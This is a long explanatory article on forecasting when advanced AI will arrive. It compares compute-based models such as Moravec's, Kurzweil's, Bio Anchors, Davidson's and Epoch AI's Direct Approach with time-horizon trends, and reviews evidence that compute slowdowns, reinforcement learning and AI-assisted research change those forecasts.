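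The clearest example of an ignored trend is another answer from the LEAP panel. Experts gave a median date of 2030 for a model that completes 8-hour tasks with 80% success. Extending the 1.5-hour record of April 2026 at even the old seven-month doubling time gives autumn 2027. The experts also forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the two forecasts together imply that the doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to at least 29. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was much closer to the trend. Naam's conversion from the capability index suggests that models had already passed 8 hours by September 2026, though the conversion is unreliable for horizons this long.

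Trends can also slow down, as scores on SWE-bench Verified did near the top of the scale. The survey's forecast of 88% for the end of 2025, the trend model's 87% and *AI 2027*'s 85% were all too high. Survey respondents had argued that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI finds the shortfall slightly puzzling, since only 5% to 10% of the problems seem to be faulty and 87% of all the problems have been solved by at least one model.

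Most of the large misses since 2021 were therefore underestimates that extrapolation would have reduced but not eliminated. For time horizons, forecasters who relied on the long-run average would have done better using the most recent rate. For MATH in 2023, however, using the most recent rate would have produced a large overestimate, because that rate came from a single jump.

The record of scored forecasts is still too small to rank the methods with confidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running score for each kind of forecaster. The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have collected a second year of forecasts, on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, which come due on 31 December 2026.

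## Predicting the date of human-level AI from computing power

Benchmark scores and time horizons are little help in forecasting AI decades ahead, so researchers have instead estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it. Later data can show whether computing power grew as fast as they expected, but their estimates of the amount required will remain untested until someone builds such an AI.

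### Matching hardware to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making these forecasts in the early 1970s. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each check:

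1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the human retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 10^14. He extrapolated the fall in computing prices and predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s, then raising the estimate to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. In 1974, Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the mid-1980s, the forecast was that a $10,000 computer would have enough power by about 2020 or 2030. The increase to 10^14 hardly changed that date, because computing prices had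 begun to fall faster.

One of these hardware forecasts came true early. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. Moravec's 2010 date was for hardware, although *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats it as his date for human-level AI. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gives 2050 as the date when robots begin to rival human intelligence.

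In his 1998 paper, Moravec wrongly assumed that nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to imitating one person, and concluded that AI research would have to wait for cheap machines. Developers now spend more than that on a single training run, because they can copy the trained model as often as they like. Moravec had seen this advantage, and expected factories to train robots on large computers and copy the results into cheaper ones.

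The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate, 10^16 calculations per second. According to the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly given 2029 as the date when an AI will be able to do everything a person can. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged that whether the software would be ready was more controversial.

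Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed. Epoch AI's price estimates for 2023 imply that $1,000 bought about 4 × 10^12 operations per second, if a chip lasts three years. His forecast was 2,500 times higher. Counting less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for AI, might raise the estimate 10 to 100 times, but it would still be at least 25 times too low. On the same assumptions, $1,000 could buy Moravec's target of 10^14 operations per second.

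Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave a probability distribution for the date of human-level AI in the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). The most likely year was 2025, the mean was 2028, and the 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036. Legg thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. The dates therefore depended heavily on Legg's judgement of progress in neuroscience and machine learning.

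Legg also predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10^18 operations per second by 2020. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest that year, reached about 4.4 × 10^17 on the standard test, and the American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. Legg has kept roughly the same date for AI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds that an AI will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do by 2028.

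*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says this approach has a surprisingly good track record, because its dates look better today than most people probably expected at the time. But the paper compares old forecasts with current ones, since there is no agreed date of arrival. The record may also look better than it is because people remember the forecasters whose dates now look plausible. Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of a hundred, so they can't both have been right about how much computing power human-level AI requires.

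### How Bio Anchors produces a date

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates the much larger amount needed to train one. Its target is transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020.
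2. Forecast how many operations a dollar will buy each year.
3. Forecast how much a developer will be willing to spend on one training run.
4. Forecast how far better algorithms will reduce the compute needed.
5. Find the probability that the affordable compute exceeds the requirement in each year.

For the first step, Cotra used four biological comparisons. One is based on all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, and treats the contribution of every animal except nematode worms as negligible. Another is based on the computation that a human brain performs in one lifetime. A third uses the amount of information in the human genome, and the fourth assumes a neural network that needs about as much computing to run as the brain.

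The neural-network comparison has three versions, which differ in how long the AI must act before it finds out whether it did well:

training compute = compute per second of running × seconds per example × number of examples

If each example lasts an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much compute. Cotra weighted the six resulting estimates and combined them into one distribution. The distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

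Cotra spent most of her time on this distribution and the least on algorithmic progress. Her main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built.

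The model gave about a 46% probability that the required compute would be affordable by 2050, and Cotra's overall median date was 2050. Cotra described the numbers in *Draft report on AI timelines* as "very much in flux", and by August 2022 had moved the median to 2040.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the report, defended it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Even as a bound, it looks weak at the early end, because it gave transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander. Many forecasters now expect human-level AI around then.

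### The report card on its growth inputs

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth assumptions in this kind of model with data from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) uses Crox's figures to explain why Cotra's model predicted such a late date for human-level AI. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close to what happened, but algorithmic efficiency grew about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

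Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that error on a logarithmic scale. Part of the mistake came from Cotra's adjustment to the AlexNet result. The computing power needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency gains of 68% a year. Using that figure unchanged would have removed nearly a third of the error in algorithmic progress. The rest came from relying on AlexNet, whose performance was easy to match by then. Erdil and Besiroglu found that measured progress in image recognition can be many times faster at a higher level of performance.

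A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth, the time needed is:

years = 12 / log10(yearly growth factor)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | Delay if AI needs 1,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (assumed) | 21.6 | 5.4 years |
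| 8.3-fold (only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13.1 | 3.3 years |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 11.7 | 2.9 years |

Counting from 2020, the first row gives 2042 and the last gives 2032. A thousandfold error in the requirement would have mattered less than the error in growth. The example illustrates how sensitive the date is to these two inputs. It does not reproduce Cotra's model, in which growth varies over time and the requirement is a wide distribution.

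The growth figures are open to dispute. Crox put growth at about 2.5-fold a year in an extension of Cotra's model and 12-fold a year in Epoch AI's data. At those rates, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 30 and 11 years, respectively. Algorithmic progress is the weakest part of the comparison. Whitfill's rough correction of Epoch AI's estimate puts it at 13% a year, and if that is right, Cotra's 30% was too high. Combined with the 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute that Alexander reports, a 13% rate would mean that twelve orders of magnitude take about 20 years.

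### The critics and what happened later

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the biological comparisons and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander judges that no such shift had occurred by early 2026. Alexander considers the closest candidate, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, too small to count. It did make compute harder to use as a measure of progress, because pretraining compute no longer tracked OpenAI's gains.

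Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's date was too late even if existing methods would take until the 2050s, because researchers would probably find better ones first. Current forecasts also give an earlier date, but so far this is because existing methods have improved quickly, not because researchers have replaced them.

Another worry was that users could get almost any date by changing the inputs. One forecaster recalled adjusting every parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, users probably started with an intuition about the date. Choosing better inputs is a legitimate use of a model, but a plausible date is weak evidence for a method this flexible.

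The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip. Alexander thinks this objection was mostly wrong, since AI seems likely to reach human level before hardware progress stops. But nostalgebraist also pointed out that Cotra had based the algorithmic forecast on little research, and that forecast turned out to have the largest error.

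Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn also criticised the use of single values for hardware and algorithmic trends, which made the range of dates too narrow. This criticism still applies. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the same twelve orders of magnitude take 14 years at the low end of Epoch AI's later interval for algorithmic progress (twofold a year) and 5 years at the high end (fiftyfold a year).

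### Davidson adds AI that speeds up research

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that help improve AI. The model divides work into tasks and tracks how many of them AI could do at each level of effective compute. In the central case, AI needs about 10,000 times more effective compute to do all tasks than to do 20% of them. As AI takes over research tasks, hardware and software improve faster, so AI can do the remaining tasks sooner.

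Davidson's settings gave a date in the early 2040s, about ten years before the Bio Anchors result. Alexander writes that the model gave 2030 when Crox reran it with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox also lowered the compute needed for full automation 5,000-fold, after judging that AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
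| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of around 2030 allows for several scenarios, including slower growth. The new requirement moved the forecast earlier by more than the new growth data did. So the report card supports faster growth, but Crox's date also depends on a guess about how much research AI could do in 2024.

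### A requirement based on text instead of the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, replaces the biological comparisons with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. It estimates how much training compute an AI would need to produce scientific writing that is hard to tell from a human expert's. Epoch AI reasons that an AI that could produce work of that quality could probably do the research too.

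The method uses the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss. This gap is the average evidence per token, on a logarithmic scale, that a perfect judge would gain about whether a person or the model wrote the text. Chinchilla's gap was about 0.25. Being 95% sure requires odds of about 20 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so a perfect judge would need about 12 tokens. Epoch AI's central guess is that a human judge needs 53 times as many, or about 640.

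The gap would have to shrink to about 0.028 for a person to need an entire scientific paper of 5,600 tokens. With the published constants and the best split between model size and data, the gap falls by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. Reaching 0.028 would take about 10^30 FLOP, or 1.4 million times Chinchilla's compute. If Chinchilla's gap was 0.16, as Besiroglu and colleagues' refit implies, the requirement would fall 18-fold even if nothing else changed.

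The length of text matters even more. Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and in this example the compute required at the two ends differs by 13 orders of magnitude. The scaling law describes precisely how fast loss falls, but the forecaster has to guess how low it must go.

Epoch AI treats the requirement as a soft upper limit, because developers may find a way to achieve good reasoning that takes less computing power than imitating human text. It therefore lowers the estimates, for example from 10^32 FLOP to 10^30. The model also reflects that training runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

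An early version gave a median of 2036. Revisions that included faster spending growth and faster algorithmic progress moved the median to 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI presents these dates as extrapolations of trends, not as its overall view.

### The same models with the tournament's inputs

Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament answered questions about several of these inputs. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the participants' answers into the early version of the Direct Approach.

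| Input or result | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic gain per year | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Growth in spending per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Spending growth affected the date most, followed closely by algorithmic progress. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the forecasters' spending figures are averages up to 2050, which could include a boom followed by a long plateau, and their question about algorithmic progress was about matching AlexNet.

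However, the superforecasters started too low, with a median forecast for the largest training run in 2024 that was below Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. Some had argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that the technology industry was cutting budgets, or that a shortage of text would keep models small.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that using the superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model moves the median date from 2050 to about 2090, with no change to the compute requirement. So far, Cotra's spending forecast has been more accurate than theirs, although Cotra also underestimated algorithmic progress if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

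The superforecasters did not believe the models' dates, even when the models used the superforecasters' own inputs. With those inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. The survey's demanding definition of transformative AI may explain part of the gap. It required world output to rise more than 15% above its previous yearly high, which might not happen even if an AI could write excellent papers. But the gap is so large that most of the superforecasters probably also doubted that reaching a certain amount of compute would be enough to produce transformative AI.

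### Using time horizons to set the requirement

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model bases its forecast on AI performance instead of the brain. Its first milestone, the Automated Coder, arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose a time horizon that would correspond to this ability, extend METR's trend to that point, and convert the result into effective compute.

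The model then simulates how quickly effective compute will grow. Shortages of chips, money or researchers slow this growth, while AI that helps with research speeds it up. The model also allows for each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because horizons may have no upper limit. Training compute is one of the inputs, but software contributes more of the progress in most simulations.

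Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters, choose their own inputs and adjust the results for what the model omits. In December, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was around the start of 2030 and Lifland's was in 2032. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave 2029 if horizon growth accelerated. It gave 2034 if the doubling time stayed constant, or 2030 if it stayed constant at the recent value of about four months.

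Changes to the structure of the model shifted the forecast even more. The project's earlier model, built for *AI 2027*, had predicted a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028, and the new model put it at about the end of 2031. Much of the difference arose because AI has a smaller effect on research in the new model before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored that new ideas become harder to find, and it contained a bug. The project attributes more of its change of view to these corrections than to new data.

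New data then brought the forecast dates forward again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Assuming a constant doubling time shows roughly how large these changes are. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 10.4 doublings above the 1.5-hour record of early 2026. The new doubling rate, which is based mainly on measurement, shortens the time these doublings take from 57 months to 42. Lowering the requirement from three years to one, a change not based mainly on measurement, removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

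By mid-2026 the project had decided that it was too unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. It added two other measures, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. Uplift is how many times faster AI makes programmers. In a simplified version, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. From Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for current uplift, this takes:

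log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months

The current value is uncertain too. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. The model gives 13 months with a starting value of 4 and 33 months with 1.2. The project's overall dates became only slightly earlier in this update. These dates are for development that goes as fast as is technically possible, so a deliberate pause would not count as an error in the model.

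### What nobody can score yet

The forecasts in these models need separate grades because some are easier to check than others. Researchers can score forecasts of spending, hardware prices and physical training compute within a few years using existing records, although company secrecy adds error. They can only partly score forecasts of algorithmic progress, because the result depends on how they measure that progress.

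Data so far can provide only a lower limit on the compute needed for human-level AI. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was not a human-level AI. To compare this with a requirement stated for 2020 algorithms, a forecaster has to add five years of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which counts against any requirement below that. At 13% a year, it was equivalent to only 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and at tenfold a year, 5 × 10^31. The lower limit therefore varies by almost five orders of magnitude, depending on a rate that researchers still dispute.

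Nothing observed so far sets an upper limit on the compute needed for human-level AI. Crox and Kokotajlo both lowered their estimates of this requirement after seeing what recent AI systems could do. That is a reasonable use of new evidence, but it means their similar dates don't independently confirm each other. Even if all the growth inputs were exactly right, the date could still be wrong by years because the required amount of compute was a guess.

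## When compute and time trends give different forecasts

While compute and training methods both improve at their usual pace, a compute curve and a time trend give nearly the same forecast. The forecasts diverge if compute growth slows, if developers improve their models with compute that the usual training figures omit, or if AI speeds up the search for better methods. By late 2026 there was some evidence of all three. Developers were also publishing less of the information that forecasters need to tell these causes apart.

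### How slower compute growth could delay progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen to METR's time horizons if developers could no longer expand their compute as fast as before. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much running more experiments helps.

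The second equation ties algorithmic progress to compute. If algorithms improve faster than experimental compute can support, the remaining ideas get harder to find and progress slows. If they improve more slowly, progress picks up. Algorithms therefore settle at a growth rate of λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, within months at recent rates. Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm, so a fall from ninefold to threefold a year counts as a halving. The first equation then gives:

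growth in time horizon = s × (growth in C + growth in A)

Here s measures how much the time horizon lengthens when compute increases and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They also observe that from 2019 to 2025 time horizons and OpenAI's total research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If training and experiments take fixed shares of that compute, s must have been constant too. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves.

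This effect is bigger than in the usual effective-compute calculation, which assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate after compute growth slows. In this model, a shortage of chips also means fewer experiments. The table compares the forecasts if compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year.

| Method | Old doubling time of 7 months becomes | Old doubling time of 3.6 months becomes | Growth in horizon over two years, starting from the 3.6-month pace |
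|---|---|---|---|
| Trend over time | 7 months | 3.6 months | 101-fold |
| Effective compute, with algorithms still improving threefold a year | 9.4 months | 4.8 months | 31-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues' model | 12.3 months | 6.3 months | 14-fold |

After one year, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of only 2.7. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview spans a factor of 6.5, so it could take about two years of measurements to tell which method was right.

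### The delays that Whitfill and colleagues derive

Whitfill and colleagues forecast compute using OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information. These imply that compute will grow at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. A 50% time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

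A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. Suppose growth drops to a quarter of its old rate in 2028. A milestone that the old trend would have reached in 2029 is then reached in 2032, three years late, and one that it would have reached in 2030 is reached in 2036, six years late.

To test their theory, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the models differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. If s is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after they adjusted for how developers had divided compute between model size and data. But they estimated most of the horizons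 from scores on other benchmarks, and the lines flattened slightly at the top. They consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The flattening would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for it, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress had a smaller effect. If staff numbers kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

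The forecast dates now look too late, because the model starts from the seven-month doubling time and horizons have grown much faster since. Time horizon growth sped up in 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth, which undermines the model's assumption that both grow at constant rates. *METR Time Horizons* concludes that capabilities depend less on compute than forecasters had believed. The model could still be right that a shortage of compute would slow progress, even if each unit of compute growth now produces more of it.

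### The argument for keeping a straight line

Some forecasters doubt that adding a slowdown to the model improves the forecast. They accept that the time-horizon trend would break if investment collapsed or AI greatly accelerated research. Until then, they expect a straight line to do better than a model that adjusts for changes in compute.

They compare this with Moore's law. In a quick analysis of data up to about 2010, chip progress tracked time slightly more closely than it tracked the industry's cumulative investment. It tracked yearly revenue and yearly investment noticeably less closely than either. A forecaster in 1990 who adjusted Moore's law for expected changes in spending might therefore have made the forecast less accurate.

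One objection is that if a large fall in investment would break the trend, a moderate fall should at least slow it. One possible answer is that several effects cancel out. Chips get harder to improve over time, but better chips also help engineers design the next ones. Some steps may also have to happen in sequence, so extra money does little to speed them up.

The analogy provides limited evidence because it compares how well lines fit past data, not how well they predicted later data, and it stops at about the time the original form of Moore's law ended. After 2010, cumulative investment would probably have been a better predictor than time, because investment also slowed. Chip-making may also be a poor comparison for AI, because manufacturers get more efficient as they produce more units, whereas a time horizon measures what a model can do after a given amount of training.

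### What chip sales and training runs show so far

Josh You documents in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. This is slower than the past growth in frontier training compute. The installed stock has grown faster than sales, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

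These figures are compatible, because the stock includes chips from earlier years. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle at about the same rate. A developer can increase its compute faster than the stock grows only by using a larger share of the chips or running them for longer. If a developer used 5% of the world's chips for a training run and doubled that share every year, it would need all of them in a little over four years.

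The largest known training run may already have fallen behind the old trend of fivefold growth a year. In December 2026 Our World in Data, which presents Epoch AI's database, put the training compute of GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. That is 1.9 times the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released 14 months earlier, while the old trend would have made it about 6.5 times. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it, so the comparison shows a slowdown only in the runs that outsiders can estimate.

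The capability index did not slow down with it. According to Epoch AI, the index frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. A line with that slope, starting from o3's score of 147 in April 2025, gives about 167 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is about 5 points above the same line.

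The time trend therefore predicted the frontier well, while a curve based on the largest known training run would have forecast much less progress. This doesn't refute Whitfill and colleagues' model, which is based on all the compute a company uses for research. That total may have kept growing while the size of single runs did not.

### When the gains come from other kinds of compute

A compute curve can also fail because it is based on the wrong compute. Most published estimates originally measured pretraining compute, but reinforcement learning can teach a model to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The model can then use inference compute to apply these skills over a long chain of reasoning.

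Loss on OpenAI's test text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that the loss then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. A forecast based on pretraining would therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

Measurements across developers suggest the same mechanism. Epoch AI found that the index frontier rose by only 6 points a year among models that don't reason at length, less than half the rate among reasoning models. It also found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. WeirdML V2 is a set of machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch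 AI suggests that these limits may explain this steady trend, since recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because developers expanded reinforcement learning, increased inference compute and trained models to write out their reasoning within the same few months. The timing of these changes also matches the accelerations only loosely. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, just after that release.

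If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, part of it may be temporary. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, while the share used for reinforcement learning starts at 1% and the amount grows tenfold a year. Reinforcement learning would take up 16% of the total after three years and 98% after five. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown because of this limit. It calculated that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still make time horizons about ten times as long as two years at the old pace would, putting them two years ahead of the old trend.

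Each forecasting method would make a different error in this case:

- A curve based on pretraining compute forecasts too little progress while reinforcement learning expands.
- A trend fitted to results since 2024 works during the expansion and forecasts too much afterwards.
- A trend fitted to the whole record since 2019 may get the later growth rate right but start from too low a level.

A model that counted pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute separately could in principle avoid all three errors, but outsiders lack the figures to fit one.

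The supply of inference compute is growing faster than chip sales suggest. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from chips running agents better than their raw speed implies. A forecaster who used raw computing capacity would therefore underestimate how much reasoning developers can give their models. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than this supply, so more users could leave less compute for each task even as the total rises.

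Pretraining has started to matter again. Mowshowitz dates OpenAI's renewed progress to GPT-5.3. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, loss would fall to that range in about five to six months at the recent rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain measured. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take roughly three to four years. Forecasts based on loss therefore also depend on which trend is chosen, since the two rates put the same milestone in spring 2027 or around 2030.

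### When AI speeds up AI research

Even if compute kept growing at its old rate, a forecast based on it could be too low if AI helped researchers find better methods. The effect would first appear as faster algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues' extended model gives a rough idea of the effect's size, because it includes research labour as well as experimental compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and staff 1.6-fold, which are their central values, algorithms improve 2.2-fold a year and time horizons double every 7.6 months.

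If AI made the effective amount of research labour grow tenfold a year instead, algorithms would improve 7.2-fold a year and horizons would double every 5.1 months. Labour would have to keep growing at that rate, because a single jump in productivity would produce a burst of progress and then growth would return to its earlier rate. Scarce compute for experiments also limits the effect, so even this large increase in labour growth makes horizons grow only about 1.5 times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that compute is the only bottleneck, which rules out any speed-up from extra labour.

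The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with that from March 2024 to October 2025.

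| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Bot Mutiny offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. The index may have underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later progress, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Either way, the Anthropic figure isn't a good estimate for the whole industry.

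METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. Taken literally, that means Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, which METR gave little weight, some employees gave estimates as high as 12 times. METR also thinks causes unrelated to AI probably contributed to the gains in late 2025.

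Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to take much of this on trust, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on these tasks matches progress on broader work. An overall speed-up at Anthropic seems likely, since even the low end of the main interval is well above 1, but outsiders can't check the judgement about how much of it is due to AI.

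A separate calculation by METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that research output also rose eightfold. Kwa applied several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, so the gain is smaller if AI writes longer or worse code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

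Few people had forecast a speed-up this large. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. A trend over time would not have predicted it either, nor would a compute curve that assumed steady algorithmic progress. Models with a feedback loop from AI to research, such as Davidson's and the AI Futures Project's, do forecast such an effect. But their dates depend heavily on the loop's strength, and METR's wide interval is consistent with very different strengths.

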